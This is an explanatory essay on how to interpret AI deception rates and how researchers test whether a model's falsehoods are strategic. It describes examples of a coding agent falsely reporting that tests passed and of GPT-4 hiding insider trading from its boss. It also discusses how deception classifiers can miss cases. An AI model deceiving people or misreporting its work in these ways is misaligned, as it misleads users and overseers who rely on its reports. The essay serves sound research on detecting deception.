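A published deception rate measures how often a model did what the test counts as deception, in situations the testers chose. Readers can compare two models' rates if the models took the same test under the same conditions and neither was much more likely to identify it as a test. The rate alone doesn't show a model's motives or how often the model will deceive people in ordinary use.

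### Evidence for the stronger reading

To show that some of the counted cases were strategic, researchers first need to establish that the model had access to the truth. They can ask the same question in different words and in different conversations. If the model consistently gives the true answer except where a lie would be advantageous, that suggests it had access to the truth. But a model that is lying may keep lying when questioned, so its actions are often better evidence than its answers. If a programming agent reports that every test passed and then goes back to repair the part that failed, it evidently had information about the failure.

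Next, researchers can change what a lie would achieve. For example, an agent might report success in 30 of 100 tasks in which a test has failed and the user can't see the results. The researchers then repeat the tasks, but tell the agent that the user can see the results. If it still reports success 29 times, it probably has a habit, like the dog that goes on whining at a sceptical owner. If the number drops to 3, what the agent says depends on what the user knows.

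Shkolnikov ran experiments on two families of openly available models. Some of the behaviour looked deceptive but arose without the mechanism that would make it deception. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred the deceptive answer. This is some of the most direct evidence so far that a language model's falsehoods can depend on their effect on someone else.

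Evidence from inside the model would help to show what it represented when it spoke, and asking it afterwards is a poor substitute. Shkolnikov imagines a model that "secretly" picks a number from 1 to 10 and answers only "done". If experimenters repeat the game with identical text up to that point, the model's internal state is the same each time. Yet when they ask for the number, it may answer 7 in one game and 3 in the next, and it can't have settled on both beforehand. Similarly, a model that explains why it lied may be making up the reason when asked.

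Internal evidence is also limited, because a classifier trained to recognise deception works on new cases only if the model's internal activity is similar each time it deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can learn to expect the attack, but the program may contain nothing that corresponds to it, since it chooses each move through a fresh search. A model might similarly deceive in a recognisable pattern without having any single internal sign of it, so a negative result from the classifier is weaker evidence than a positive one.

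Even if all three kinds of evidence agree, the model may be pursuing an aim that someone gave it. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager that traded on a forbidden tip and then hid this from its boss. Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, so the result does not show that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own. He is right about that, but companies also give their models roles, targets and pressure, and a deceived client is no better off because the aim came from someone else. Where the aim came from matters more to the developers, who need to know whether to change the instructions or the model.
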